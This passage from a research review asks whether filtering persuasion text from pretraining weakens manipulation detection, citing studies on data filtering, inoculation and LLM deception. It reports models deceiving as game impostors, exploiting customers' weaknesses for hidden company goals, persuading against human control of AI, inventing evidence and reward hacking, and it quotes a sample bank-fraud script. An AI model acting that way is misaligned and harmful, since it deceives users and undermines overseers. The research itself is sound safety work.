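If toxicity behaves the same way, a filter might weaken recognition only a little as long as enough examples remain, and considerably once they become too rare. Larger models might also need fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish that. But a fact links two specific names, whereas toxicity covers many different remarks, so it's unclear what would count as one appearance of it. The study is also correlational, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

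A model can also perform well without a simple internal representation. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text of the 7-billion-parameter model. The edits worked for just 44% of these pairs, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. A filtered model might likewise have no clear direction for toxicity and still detect it in a more complicated way. Full fine-tuning could use what a linear probe would miss, although it did not close the gap for Longpre and colleagues.

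Overlap between features can also help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, which represented words as features in 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words overlapped in ways that made use of words' tendency to occur together. For another 4,073 words, the network had to filter out interference. Li and colleagues' entanglement measure counts both helpful and harmful overlap, so a high score does not by itself mean that a feature is hard to detect.

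Overlap between features should matter less in bigger models. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), where features overlapped heavily, doubling the number of dimensions roughly halved the resulting error, largely regardless of how common the different features were. Language models followed the same pattern. However, this finding is about total error, and rare features could still account for a disproportionate share of it.

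### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three ways of filtering. One dropped whole documents that a classifier labelled as medical. The other two, masking and removal, acted on individual tokens. Masking let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them, while removal replaced them with a placeholder.

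The filtered models lost a lot of medical knowledge. With removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

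Rathi and Radford then fitted linear probes to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones, using about 2 million labelled tokens. The non-medical text included biology and chemistry papers, so the test was not especially easy. The probes were only slightly less accurate on filtered models than on unfiltered ones. Small models with token filtering did worst, but their disadvantage shrank as the models grew. So filtering can remove most of what a model knows about a subject while leaving it able to recognise the subject almost as well.

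Longpre and colleagues also gave their models plenty of labelled examples, so these can't explain the contrast with toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that their probes mainly separated tokens the model had trained on from tokens it had not. Similarly, someone who knows no Finnish can sort Finnish pages from English ones very accurately, because the Finnish pages are the ones they can't read.

Other research supports the idea that unfamiliar material stands out inside a model. Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever appear in its training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that these tokens never acquire a meaningful representation and end up isolated from the rest, and that one method of finding them searches for dense clusters. This would help explain why a probe can easily separate a group of unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones, and it suggests that the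 unfamiliar tokens may be hard to tell apart from each other.

Models register unfamiliar names as well as unfamiliar tokens. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal features in Gemma 2 2B that respond differently to entities familiar to the model, such as Sony, and unfamiliar ones, such as an invented plant called Glibberthorn. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that probes could separate real from made-up names in every family of models tested. In one model, pushing one way along the familiarity direction raised the refusal rate for questions about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing the other way cut the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

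These studies make Rathi and Radford's explanation plausible, but none tested it on the medical models. Researchers could check it by running the medical probe on another subject missing from the training text. If the probe responds to unfamiliarity, it should wrongly classify that subject as medicine.

### Noticing a subject and judging within it

Unfamiliarity can help a model recognise that a text belongs to a subject filtered out of its training data, but not tell texts within that subject apart, because they are all unfamiliar. Similarly, someone who knows no Finnish can spot a Finnish letter but can't tell whether it is a threat or an invitation.

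Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which the filter targeted as medical. Models with token filtering did much worse at this than unfiltered models, even though they were about as good at telling either kind of text from non-medical text. Models with document filtering did not have this weakness, probably because document filtering let more medical text through. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and the document filter dropped only 18% of them.

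This is the result that best fits the familiarity explanation, but it comes only from the study's smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. The gap in telling medical from non-medical text closed as models grew, so the gap in telling neurology from infectious disease might close too, but nobody appears to have checked.

Toxicity detection is more like judging within a subject. A model trained without medicine would hardly have seen the words "thrombectomy" and "perfusion". But as Rathi and Radford point out, a model whose training text was filtered for toxicity has still seen the words that make up toxic remarks, just not in toxic contexts. For example, "We all know what people like him are after" uses only common words, and is insulting because of how the speaker uses them. Subject matter doesn't help much in telling toxic from harmless text either, since Toxigen's harmless statements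 are about the same minority groups as its toxic ones.

Rathi and Radford give sample answers from their chat models to the question of how to tell a cold from Covid. The unfiltered model compared symptoms. All three filtered models took "cold" in its everyday sense of low temperature, and one replied that Covid is typically associated with temperatures below 0°C. This is a single question, and the models were small, but it suggests that a filtered model may misread familiar words used in an unfamiliar sense without detecting anything unusual in the text.

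A rare word has its own entry in the vocabulary, so the model can tell it apart from other words even when it has learned almost nothing about it. A rare use of common words has no such entry, so the model has to represent it as a pattern across words that already have other uses, and such patterns compete for space. The toy network of Li and colleagues had this problem because its rare rule used the same four symbols as the common ones. Their explanation therefore applies most naturally to toxicity, and Rathi and Radford's to technical subjects such as medicine. Whether manipulation is closer to toxicity or to medicine depends on what a persuasion filter would remove.

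Many subjects require a model both to recognise the subject and to judge the content. A model trained without medical text might recognise that a message gives medical advice but be unable to judge whether the advice is dangerous. Recognising the subject is enough if the developer wants the model to refuse all medical questions. But if the developer wants it to flag only bad advice, a detector that relied on unfamiliarity would not work, because it would either flag both good and bad advice or pass both.

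For the simpler task, Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

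Document filtering, the method closest to the toxicity filters of Longpre and colleagues, gave a worse result. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, although probes could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens in such models. Evidently, a model does not always learn to act on information that a probe can find. The form of the answer may be part of the problem, because the same kind of model refused few ordinary questions when Rathi and Radford taught it to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. A developer who tests a filtered model only with probes could therefore overestimate how well it will work as a detector.

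## What would a persuasion filter remove?

Persuasion text includes writing that persuades, writing that explains how to persuade, and writing that warns about persuasion. A detector could learn something different from each kind, and a filter that removes one may leave almost all of the others.

### Persuading, explaining and warning

Take a common telephone fraud, in which the caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. The caller's script is performed persuasion:

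"Someone is emptying your account as we speak. I can move your money somewhere safe, but don't mention this at your branch. We think one of the staff is involved."

Advertisements, campaign speeches and charity appeals are also performed persuasion, and much of it is honest. A model trained on a lot of it can learn how such messages sound and which moves go together, such as the script's sudden loss followed by a reason for secrecy. But the script isn't labeled as fraud, and real fraud teams also sound urgent, so the model would need other text to learn that anything is wrong.

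A manual for callers would describe the technique instead:

"Open with a loss that is already under way. People who are watching their money disappear don't ask who is calling. Then give them a reason to keep quiet."

Sales manuals and textbooks on the psychology of influence explain legal forms of persuasion. A detector could learn from them what a tactic is for, which should help it recognize the tactic in a new scam, such as a call from someone pretending to be from the tax office. However, these books may contain few actual messages, and a detector that knows a principle may still fail to spot it in a real conversation.

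A bank's advice leaflet is a warning:

"We will never ask you to move money to keep it safe. If a caller tells you not to speak to our staff, hang up. He wants to keep you away from anyone who would recognise the trick."

Like warning leaflets, analyses of propaganda and accounts of coercive relationships often quote manipulative wording, identify it as manipulative and explain why. This makes them similar to the labelled examples that developers use to train detectors. They also reveal the trick to anyone who wants to use it, but a leaflet gives much less practice than a thousand persuasion scripts. Page for page, warnings probably improve detection the most and skill at manipulation the least, though nobody appears to have measured this.

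### Filtering by topic or by performance

A topic-based filter looks for text about persuasion. It would delete both manuals and warnings, because they share a vocabulary ("scam", "victim", "manipulate", "gaslighting"). It would leave most of the scripts, because fraudsters don't use these words about themselves. The filtered model could still learn to write a convincing script by imitation, but it would have read little that explains why the script is wrong.

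A filter aimed at performed manipulation would instead remove fraudulent emails and deceptive advertisements, and keep the manuals and leaflets. The model would learn a good deal about manipulation from descriptions but be trained on few examples of it.

These filters should weaken detection in different ways:

| Filter aimed at | Mostly removes | Mostly keeps | Likely effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
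| The topic of persuasion | Manuals, warnings | Scripts, advertisements, speeches | Worse from instructions alone, but labelled examples could restore much of it |
| Performed manipulation | Scam messages, deceptive advertisements | Manuals, warnings | Well-documented tactics still caught, but subtle or new wording missed more often, perhaps even after fine-tuning |

The predictions follow from what each filter leaves in the training text. Topic filtering leaves the patterns, so the model mainly lacks the link between them and the word "manipulation", which fine-tuning can supply. The other filter leaves the word and its definition but few of the patterns. This is closer to how Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic text, where fine-tuning did not fully close the gap.

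A topic filter could still make a model less inclined to manipulate, because removing text about a behaviour can change how often a model chooses it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used word lists to remove text about AI systems, from fiction about evil machines to research on how AI might deceive people. The lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then tested models of 6.9 billion parameters on invented scenarios that offered a well-behaved action and a harmful one. The unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

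But adding text worked better than removing it. When Tice and colleagues left the collection unfiltered and added invented stories of AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the data, the figure fell to 9%. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that, in text about animal welfare, passages that made moral judgements shifted a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. Warnings about manipulation also make moral judgements. Deleting them might therefore make a model less reluctant to manipulate as well as less able to detect manipulation, though neither study tested detection.

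### How developers build filters, and how the filters err

Most filters for toxic text block certain web addresses, search for listed words or use a trained classifier, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues combined a word list with a classifier for their biological-threat filter.

O'Brien and colleagues started from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had identified as relevant. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their biology papers were in these 15,000. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library". If a document contained at least two of them, a small classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents determined whether to remove it. Their strongest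 filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, or 8.42% of pretraining documents.

In tests, the word list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that should have been flagged, was 58% on scientific papers and related texts, and 44% once the test included ordinary web pages. Precision was probably even lower on the real pretraining data. The researchers ran the classifier over the flagged documents and removed only those it scored above 0.5, which were 0.94% of pretraining documents and about one in nine of those flagged.

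Even the two stages together made odd mistakes, partly because O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold very low to avoid missing anything. The filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. These mistakes did little damage because a model can learn general skills from other text. Average scores on general tests were 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with the strongest filter, while accuracy on the harder biological-threat questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%.

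Anthropic's weapons filter used only a classifier. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.94 for their small fine-tuned classifier and 0.96 for the larger model working from instructions. F1 combines precision with the share of targets caught, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers do not report what share of the pretraining data their filter removed.

A language model wrote the test documents behind those scores, and the ranking did not hold on real text. When Chen and colleagues added the larger model as a second check, the resulting filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suggest that real documents differ from the invented ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a short instruction. Manipulation would be even harder to define than harm.

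A filter for performed manipulation could also remove warnings, because warnings quote what they warn against. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected hateful and false statements along with replies that rebutted them. GPT-4, the best of the models they tried, misclassified 20% of the replies to hate as hateful and 23% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. A much smaller classifier, built to detect fake news, labelled 98% of the rebuttals as misinformation.

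Newer models probably do better, and Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors by explaining the distinction in the prompt. But a pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers usually filter it with small classifiers that need little compute. A filter meant to keep the bank's leaflet might still delete it because it quotes the caller.

The same error may have affected the toxicity experiments. Longpre and colleagues filtered their data with Perspective, a classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate in tests by Gligorić and colleagues. Some of the detection loss could therefore have come from removing rebuttals rather than abuse. If so, a filter that reliably kept warnings would harm detection less than the toxicity results suggest.

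*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes writing a short sentence that sums up the unwanted rhetoric, such as a white supremacist slogan. A language model estimates how likely that sentence is as a continuation of each document, and the filter removes documents where it is likely. The slogan should be less likely to follow a rebuttal than a racist essay. This method suits movements with recognisable slogans, but manipulation has no single message, since the same false urgency can be used to sell a boiler service or a cryptocurrency.

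### Why persuasion is harder to mark off than biology

Unlike text about biological threats, persuasive text is common and mostly non-technical. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large web collection into nine main kinds of writing. Advertisements and commercial sites made up 421 billion tokens, and opinionated writing such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons made up 416 billion. Each is about 15% of the total across the nine kinds, although some documents are counted in more than one. News stories, forum arguments and novels also contain persuasion.

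Removing all of this would hurt the model in other ways. Myntti and colleagues trained small models, each on a single kind of writing. The model trained on advertisements was among the worst, so removing advertisements might do little harm. But the model trained on opinion was the fourth best of twelve and did especially well on questions about social situations and common sense. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions also raised average performance considerably. A developer would therefore want to keep most persuasive writing and remove only the manipulative part.

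Manipulation is difficult to identify from the text alone. "Only two rooms left at this price" is useful information if it is true and a pressure tactic if it is false, but the web page looks the same either way. The writer's intent matters too. A friend who writes "please don't tell anyone about this" may be planning a surprise party or isolating someone from her family. A biology filter doesn't have this problem, because a method for growing a virus is equally dangerous whatever the motive.

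Labelled examples are also scarce. Kong wrote in 2025 that no existing dataset marked the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation. Kong planned to have researchers label about 1,000 online comments of each kind by hand, because the judgement is subtle and takes effort. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues had about 90,000 biology papers that experts had already sorted. The most helpful examples would be pairs like the two hotel pages, which are alike in wording but different in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that many artificial datasets for training safety classifiers have too few of these pairs.

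### Is manipulation more like toxicity or medicine?

Toxicity is the better comparison for performed manipulation, because both use familiar words in ways that a filtered model would rarely have seen. Manipulation may be the harder case, since some toxic text is profane and profanity has its own words. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which sets out to build word lists for analysing persuasion, asks for formal phrases such as "in conclusion" and "on the grounds that". Removing every text with those phrases would not leave a usable collection.

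Manuals and warnings are more like medical text because they use technical terms such as "phishing", "love bombing" and "coercive control", so a word list could find many of these documents. A model that had never been trained on these subjects might also identify such text as unfamiliar, just as the medically filtered models could still identify medical text.

Recognising writing about manipulation would be of little use to a detector, which has to judge the messages themselves. A model that relied on unfamiliar vocabulary would flag a leaflet about manipulation but miss a fraudulent caller's script, because the script contains no technical terms. Telling a manipulative appeal from an honest one is closer to telling two medical subjects apart, and small models with token filtering did much worse at that task.

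O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their filter worked because it targeted precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Some manipulation depends on specific facts, such as how a particular bank verifies its customers, but most needs only a general sense of what frightens or flatters people, which a model can learn from ordinary writing.

### How much would survive?

A persuasion filter might therefore change very little. Suppose 2% of a collection of 500 billion tokens is manipulative and a filter removes 90% of that portion. The model would still train on a billion tokens of manipulation. For the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied, a few thousand appearances were enough for a model to form a clear internal representation. Manipulation is more varied than a fact about a capital city, but a billion tokens is a lot of text.

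Much of the persuasion material that survived the filter would be in documents that are harmless overall, such as a novel with one scene of blackmail or a recipe page that ends with a fraudulent comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how outsiders could plant propaganda on ordinary websites, and points out that the usual quality filters, which judge whole documents, were not designed to catch it. Models can learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

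Later training can also add persuasive skill, and filtering the pretraining text would not prevent this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on pairs of claims and arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive.

A filter aimed at examples of people manipulating others would barely change a model's ability to manipulate or to detect manipulation if enough of those examples survived. A filter that selects by topic could do worse. It might remove most warnings about manipulation, because they use terms it can search for, and leave the manipulation scripts. The model would then manipulate about as well as an unfiltered one but be worse at recognising manipulation.

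## Does recognising manipulation need the knowledge used to practise it?

The case against persuasion filtering assumes that a model uses the same knowledge to manipulate people and to recognise manipulation. If it does, any filter that weakens one ability also weakens the other, but if it doesn't, a well-aimed filter could reduce manipulation without weakening detection. Psychologists have tested the link in people, and AI researchers have more recently begun to compare the two abilities in language models.

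### What people learn from studying persuasion

The idea of persuasion knowledge comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people develop beliefs about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and use these beliefs to cope with persuasion. A shopper who knows that "last one in stock" is a sales tactic can give it less weight, and could also use it to sell a car. According to a summary of the model in a set of course notes, *Persuasion and attitude change*, people switch easily between persuading and being persuaded, and their knowledge stays the same. Later work has concentrated on people being persuaded. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define persuasion knowledge as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope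 to achieve.

Experiments show that teaching people about manipulation helps them recognise it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos explaining emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They tested the videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. Without practising manipulation themselves, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content.

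Practising manipulation also seems to help people recognise it. In the online game *Bad News*, players act as misinformation creators and learn six common strategies by using them, according to the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) ran two experiments with 2,188 of the game's visitors and found that fifteen minutes of play made people more resistant to real misinformation that used manipulation techniques.

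These benefits may depend on how people are tested. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that most of the evidence comes from asking people directly about techniques, and that people may not spot them unprompted. This matters less for a classifier, which a developer asks to check every text, than for a model that encounters manipulation during another task. The participants also differed from a filtered model because they had seen advertisements all their lives. The experiments therefore show that extra knowledge helps, but they don't show how well someone without any would do.

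### Are good liars good lie detectors?

Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, used a game to measure how well the same 51 adults could deceive others and detect deception. The players first recorded their opinions on subjects such as banning smoking in public places. In each round, one player drew a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spent about 20 seconds arguing for a real or false opinion while the others judged whether it was real. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

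Judges were right only 54.1% of the time. Those who were better at catching lies were also harder to catch when they lied, with a correlation of about 0.35. Neither skill was related to empathy or, among the 31 who took an IQ test, to intelligence. The link is modest, with one skill accounting for about 12% of the variation in the other. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.57.

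A later study with 75 adults, *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, found the link again, but it cites two earlier studies that did not, possibly because their liars and judges never interacted. Timing may explain part of the link. In the first game, players paused an average of 6.5 seconds before lying and 4.6 before telling the truth. The later study suggests that judges treat a long pause as a warning sign and that good liars keep their pauses short. Someone who knows about this cue can use it both to lie and to spot lies, but a written message has no pauses, so this part of the link would not carry over to a model that reads text.

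### Are the most deceptive models the best detectors?

A language model reads and writes with the same parameters, but the two abilities may not share all their knowledge. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal language theory, argues that they can still differ in how much computation they need and fail in different ways. A model can estimate how probable each word of a text is, but recognition takes more than a probability. For example, a model could predict a fraudulent caller's next line very well without connecting the script to fraud.

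In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared the two abilities in 18 models by having them play a text version of the game of that name. Five crewmates try to complete tasks while two impostors try to kill them without being identified. The players hold meetings to discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. The researchers rated each model separately in each role over 2,054 games, using the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten times as often as the opponent.

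Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems were much better than the others as impostors, but no better as crewmates. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. So better manipulators were not generally better at detecting manipulation.

However, the crewmate rating is a rough measure of detection. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone. Each crewmate also has four teammates, while an impostor has only one, so a single good detector has less influence on the outcome. Both features could hide real differences in detection.

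Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also examined features inside Llama 3.3, which they labelled automatically according to the texts that activated them most. A feature labelled as acts of deception separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 85.1%, while one labelled as discussion of manipulation and fraud reached only 67.5%. A third, labelled as contexts involving deception or lying, scored 18.2%, so it was usually more active in crewmates. The researchers suggest that it may respond when someone analyses deception rather than commits it. A model may therefore represent practising deception differently from discussing it. But automatic labels are approximate, and pushing the model's activations along such features did not make impostors more honest, so the features may play no part in producing deception.

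*WOLF* (2025) summarises two earlier games with a similar imbalance. In one, models lied but were easily deceived. In the other, GPT-4 lied convincingly but detected lies poorly. These results suggest that detecting lies was harder for the models than telling them, but we can't infer from this whether the best liars were also the best detectors.

"Better manipulator" is also unlikely to describe a single trait. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to office-style tasks. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each environment and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.055 on average). The strongest influences on manipulation were instructions and incentives when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, and task difficulty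 when they had a reason to misrepresent facts. The study measured how often models manipulate, not how well, but skill may also vary between tasks. If it does, the result of comparing it with detection could depend on the kind of manipulation tested.

### Giving in and failing to notice

Several studies compare models' skill at persuading with their skill at resisting persuasion, which is easier to measure than detection. In *AREG* (2026), Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to talk each other out of money. Better persuaders tended to be better at resisting, but the correlation was weak (0.33). In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), however, the most persuasive models, from the Mistral and Phi-3 families, were among the easiest to persuade.

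These results are weak evidence about detection, because a model could notice manipulation and still give in. Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested leading models on dangerous websites, online shopping scams and unsafe computer code. All were highly susceptible to malicious advice, and being good at a task did not reliably make a model more vigilant. Performance improved when a separate procedure used each model's estimate of the advice's value to decide whether to act on it. The models may therefore have had relevant knowledge that they did not reliably use.

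Noticing persuasion may still help a model resist it. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran the same money game with 15 models and recorded the models' private reasoning. On turns when a model named the other side's persuasion attempt in this reasoning, its odds of giving anything away were about a third lower than on its other turns. Naming the attempt may not have caused the refusal, since a model already inclined to refuse has more reason to comment on the pressure.

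### What happens when developers train a model to persuade?

Comparing the same model before and after persuasion training avoids the many other differences between models. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 arguments for claims on harmless topics, after discarding every argument written to deceive. They then had simulated users express doubt about various claims and counted how often the model tried to change the users' minds without being told to.

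After fine-tuning, the model's attempts to persuade rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 25% to 33% on claims that would undermine human control of AI. On plainly harmful claims, such as one in favour of kidnapping, they rose from zero to 4%. They barely changed on controversial topics. The original model usually gave balanced answers, while the fine-tuned one tended to take a side. It may therefore have picked up a habit of arguing without learning anything new about how people are persuaded.

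Chang and colleagues did not test whether the model also became better at detecting persuasion. Neither did *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which used the same collection of arguments and measured how much the resulting texts changed people's attitudes.

Sadab and colleagues tested resistance to persuasion instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 conversations in which it always played the persuader. They then gave it $100 and told it to keep as much as it could while other models asked for money. It gave away 83.5% on average, compared with 12.4% before training. Words associated with resistance also became 67% less common in its private reasoning.

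If practising persuasion taught a model to recognise it, we might expect the fine-tuned model to keep more of its money. But the training conversations contained almost no refusals, so the model may have recognised the appeals as well as before but become less likely to refuse them. Asking it to label persuasive messages before and after the training would test whether its ability to recognise them had changed.

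### Can a model catch itself manipulating?

A model might also need to recognise manipulation in its own answers. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI systems made a model choose harmful actions less often. In an online discussion of their work, one commenter argued that such filtering could backfire later in training, giving the example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A model that had never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often. But if it discovered the behaviour and training rewarded it, the model would lack the context to see what was wrong. It would be less likely to correct itself, and training on such examples would be more likely to make it misbehave in other ways.

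The same could happen with manipulation. Wen and colleagues' model learned to invent evidence because raters approved of the results. A model that understands how invented evidence misleads readers could recognise that it is inventing evidence and stop, whereas a filtered model might treat the invention as part of a good answer. Even so, filtering could reduce manipulation overall. If it halved the number of attempts, the share that went uncorrected would have to double to cancel the gain.

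One of the researchers behind the study replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Their main concern was that a filtered model would understand AI risks poorly and so be less useful for safety research and advising policymakers. They preferred to add examples of good behaviour, which had worked better in their experiments. Many of these examples show an AI considering a harmful action, explaining its appeal and then rejecting it, so the model learns about the behaviour together with the reasons against it.

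The researcher also suggested leaving the information in and training the model to act as a new character unconnected with the AI systems it had read about. Some examples could show this character learning to exploit a flawed scoring system but otherwise behaving well. The commenter was much more supportive of adding good examples but doubted that the character could stay separate in practice, because what a model learns in pretraining tends to shape how it behaves later.

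Neither side had measured self-correction. Tang and Khanna's experiment gives the commenter some support, since one method of training models not to lie also stopped them mentioning the pressure to lie. But ignorance might also protect a model. The commenter's concern comes from experiments in which models misbehaved more widely after learning to exploit their scoring, apparently because they took this as a sign that they were badly behaved in general. A model that didn't see manipulation as such a sign might learn one bad trick without misbehaving more widely.

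### Which knowledge is shared?

Comparing existing models can't show what removing persuasion text from training data would do. The 18 models in the *Among Us* study had almost certainly all read large amounts of it, so the differences between them probably came from their size and later training. Among people who can see, skill at painting may have little to do with skill at spotting forgeries, yet both depend on sight. Similarly, skill at manipulation and skill at detecting it could be uncorrelated across unfiltered models, and both could still get worse without persuasion text. A strong correlation wouldn't be conclusive either, because generally capable models might do well at both tasks for unrelated reasons.

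The knowledge most likely to serve both purposes is an understanding of what a tactic does to its target. Someone who knows that a false deadline stops people from checking a claim can use one or be suspicious of one. The experiments with videos and games fit this view, since people recognised manipulation better after learning how it works by watching or practising it. This adds to the case that a topic filter would weaken detection, because it removes explanations of how manipulation works.

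The willingness to manipulate seems easier to separate from the knowledge needed to recognise manipulation. Chang and colleagues used only about 1,000 arguments to change how often a model tried to persuade, which suggests that developers could also change its willingness to manipulate after pretraining without removing what it knows. Fluency in writing persuasive messages may be partly separable too, because a detector has to recognise convincing messages but not write them.

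## How well do unfiltered models detect manipulation?

Filtering out persuasion knowledge can weaken detection only if unfiltered models can detect manipulation to begin with. Fine-tuned models now detect some kinds of manipulation well, but models given only instructions often do little better than guessing. The task is hard partly because people disagree about which texts are manipulative.

### Telling exploitation from sales talk

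Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied chatbots that advise a company's customers while pursuing a goal the customers can't see. They compiled 540 everyday choices between two options, such as a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each of 15 models to make each choice 20 times without a company goal, and kept a choice only if the model clearly preferred one option. The other option then became the company's goal, so a model that promoted it was going against its own advice.

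Each customer's message mentioned a weakness, such as anxiety or a lack of money, or stated the opposite. The researchers collected 619,600 replies from chatbots whose instructions ranged from setting no goal to setting a goal they had to hide. Two other language models labelled the replies. A reply was a push if it steered the customer towards the company's goal. A push was exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to accept, to decide at once or to stop asking other people, but sympathy alone didn't count. For example, one chatbot exploited a customer's lack of money by recommending the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

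In the hardest test, detectors had to distinguish exploitative pushes from those that argued for the option on its merits. Jiang and colleagues trained the detectors on 5,252 labelled replies from nine open models with an openly stated goal, then tested them on new scenarios, other kinds of instruction and six other models. The table gives averages over five families of models.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
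|---|---|---|
| Word counts, customer's message only | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Word counts, reply only | 69.6% | 63.7% |
| Word counts, message and reply | 67.8% | 62.3% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned, reply only | 86.7% | 79.3% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned, message and reply | 90.6% | 83.0% |
| Phi-4, instructions only | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, instructions only | 64.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 66.6% | 61.5% |

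The last two judged only replies written with an openly stated goal, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the rest.

These scores slightly overstate how well the detectors find manipulation, because the test also counts replies that use a customer's strength, such as recommending an upgrade because money is no issue, which is closer to ordinary selling than to manipulation. On the open models, DeBERTa's AUROC was between 79.3% and 89.4% for replies to customers who had mentioned a weakness, depending on the weakness, and between 91.0% and 94.0% for replies to the matched customers with a strength.

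### What can a detector do without pretraining?

The word-count detector uses logistic regression. It looks at which words and pairs of words a text contains, gives more importance to unusual ones, and estimates the chance of exploitation as

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)).

Each *x* measures how prominent a word or pair of words is in the text, and the detector learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from the labelled replies. "Since you" and "given your" are among the most predictive phrases.

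For every kind of customer message, Jiang and colleagues included as many exploitative replies as other pushes, so a detector can't succeed by assuming that anxious customers receive manipulative replies. The score of 50% on the customer's message alone is a check on this balance.

The score of 69.6% on the reply matters more here because this detector had no pretraining. It learned about language and people only from the labelled replies, so a pretraining filter would have nothing to remove. If a filtered model scored 70% after the same training, the score would not be evidence that it had kept any persuasion knowledge.

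DeBERTa, a pretrained model often used for classifying text, reached 86.7% with the same replies. The 17-point difference is roughly the most that filtering could take off the score on this test. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because a persuasion filter would leave most of what a model knows about language. DeBERTa also takes full account of word order, which word counts mostly ignore. Adding the customer's message raised DeBERTa's score to 90.6% but slightly lowered the score of the word-count detector, which cannot connect a phrase in the reply with a fact in the message.

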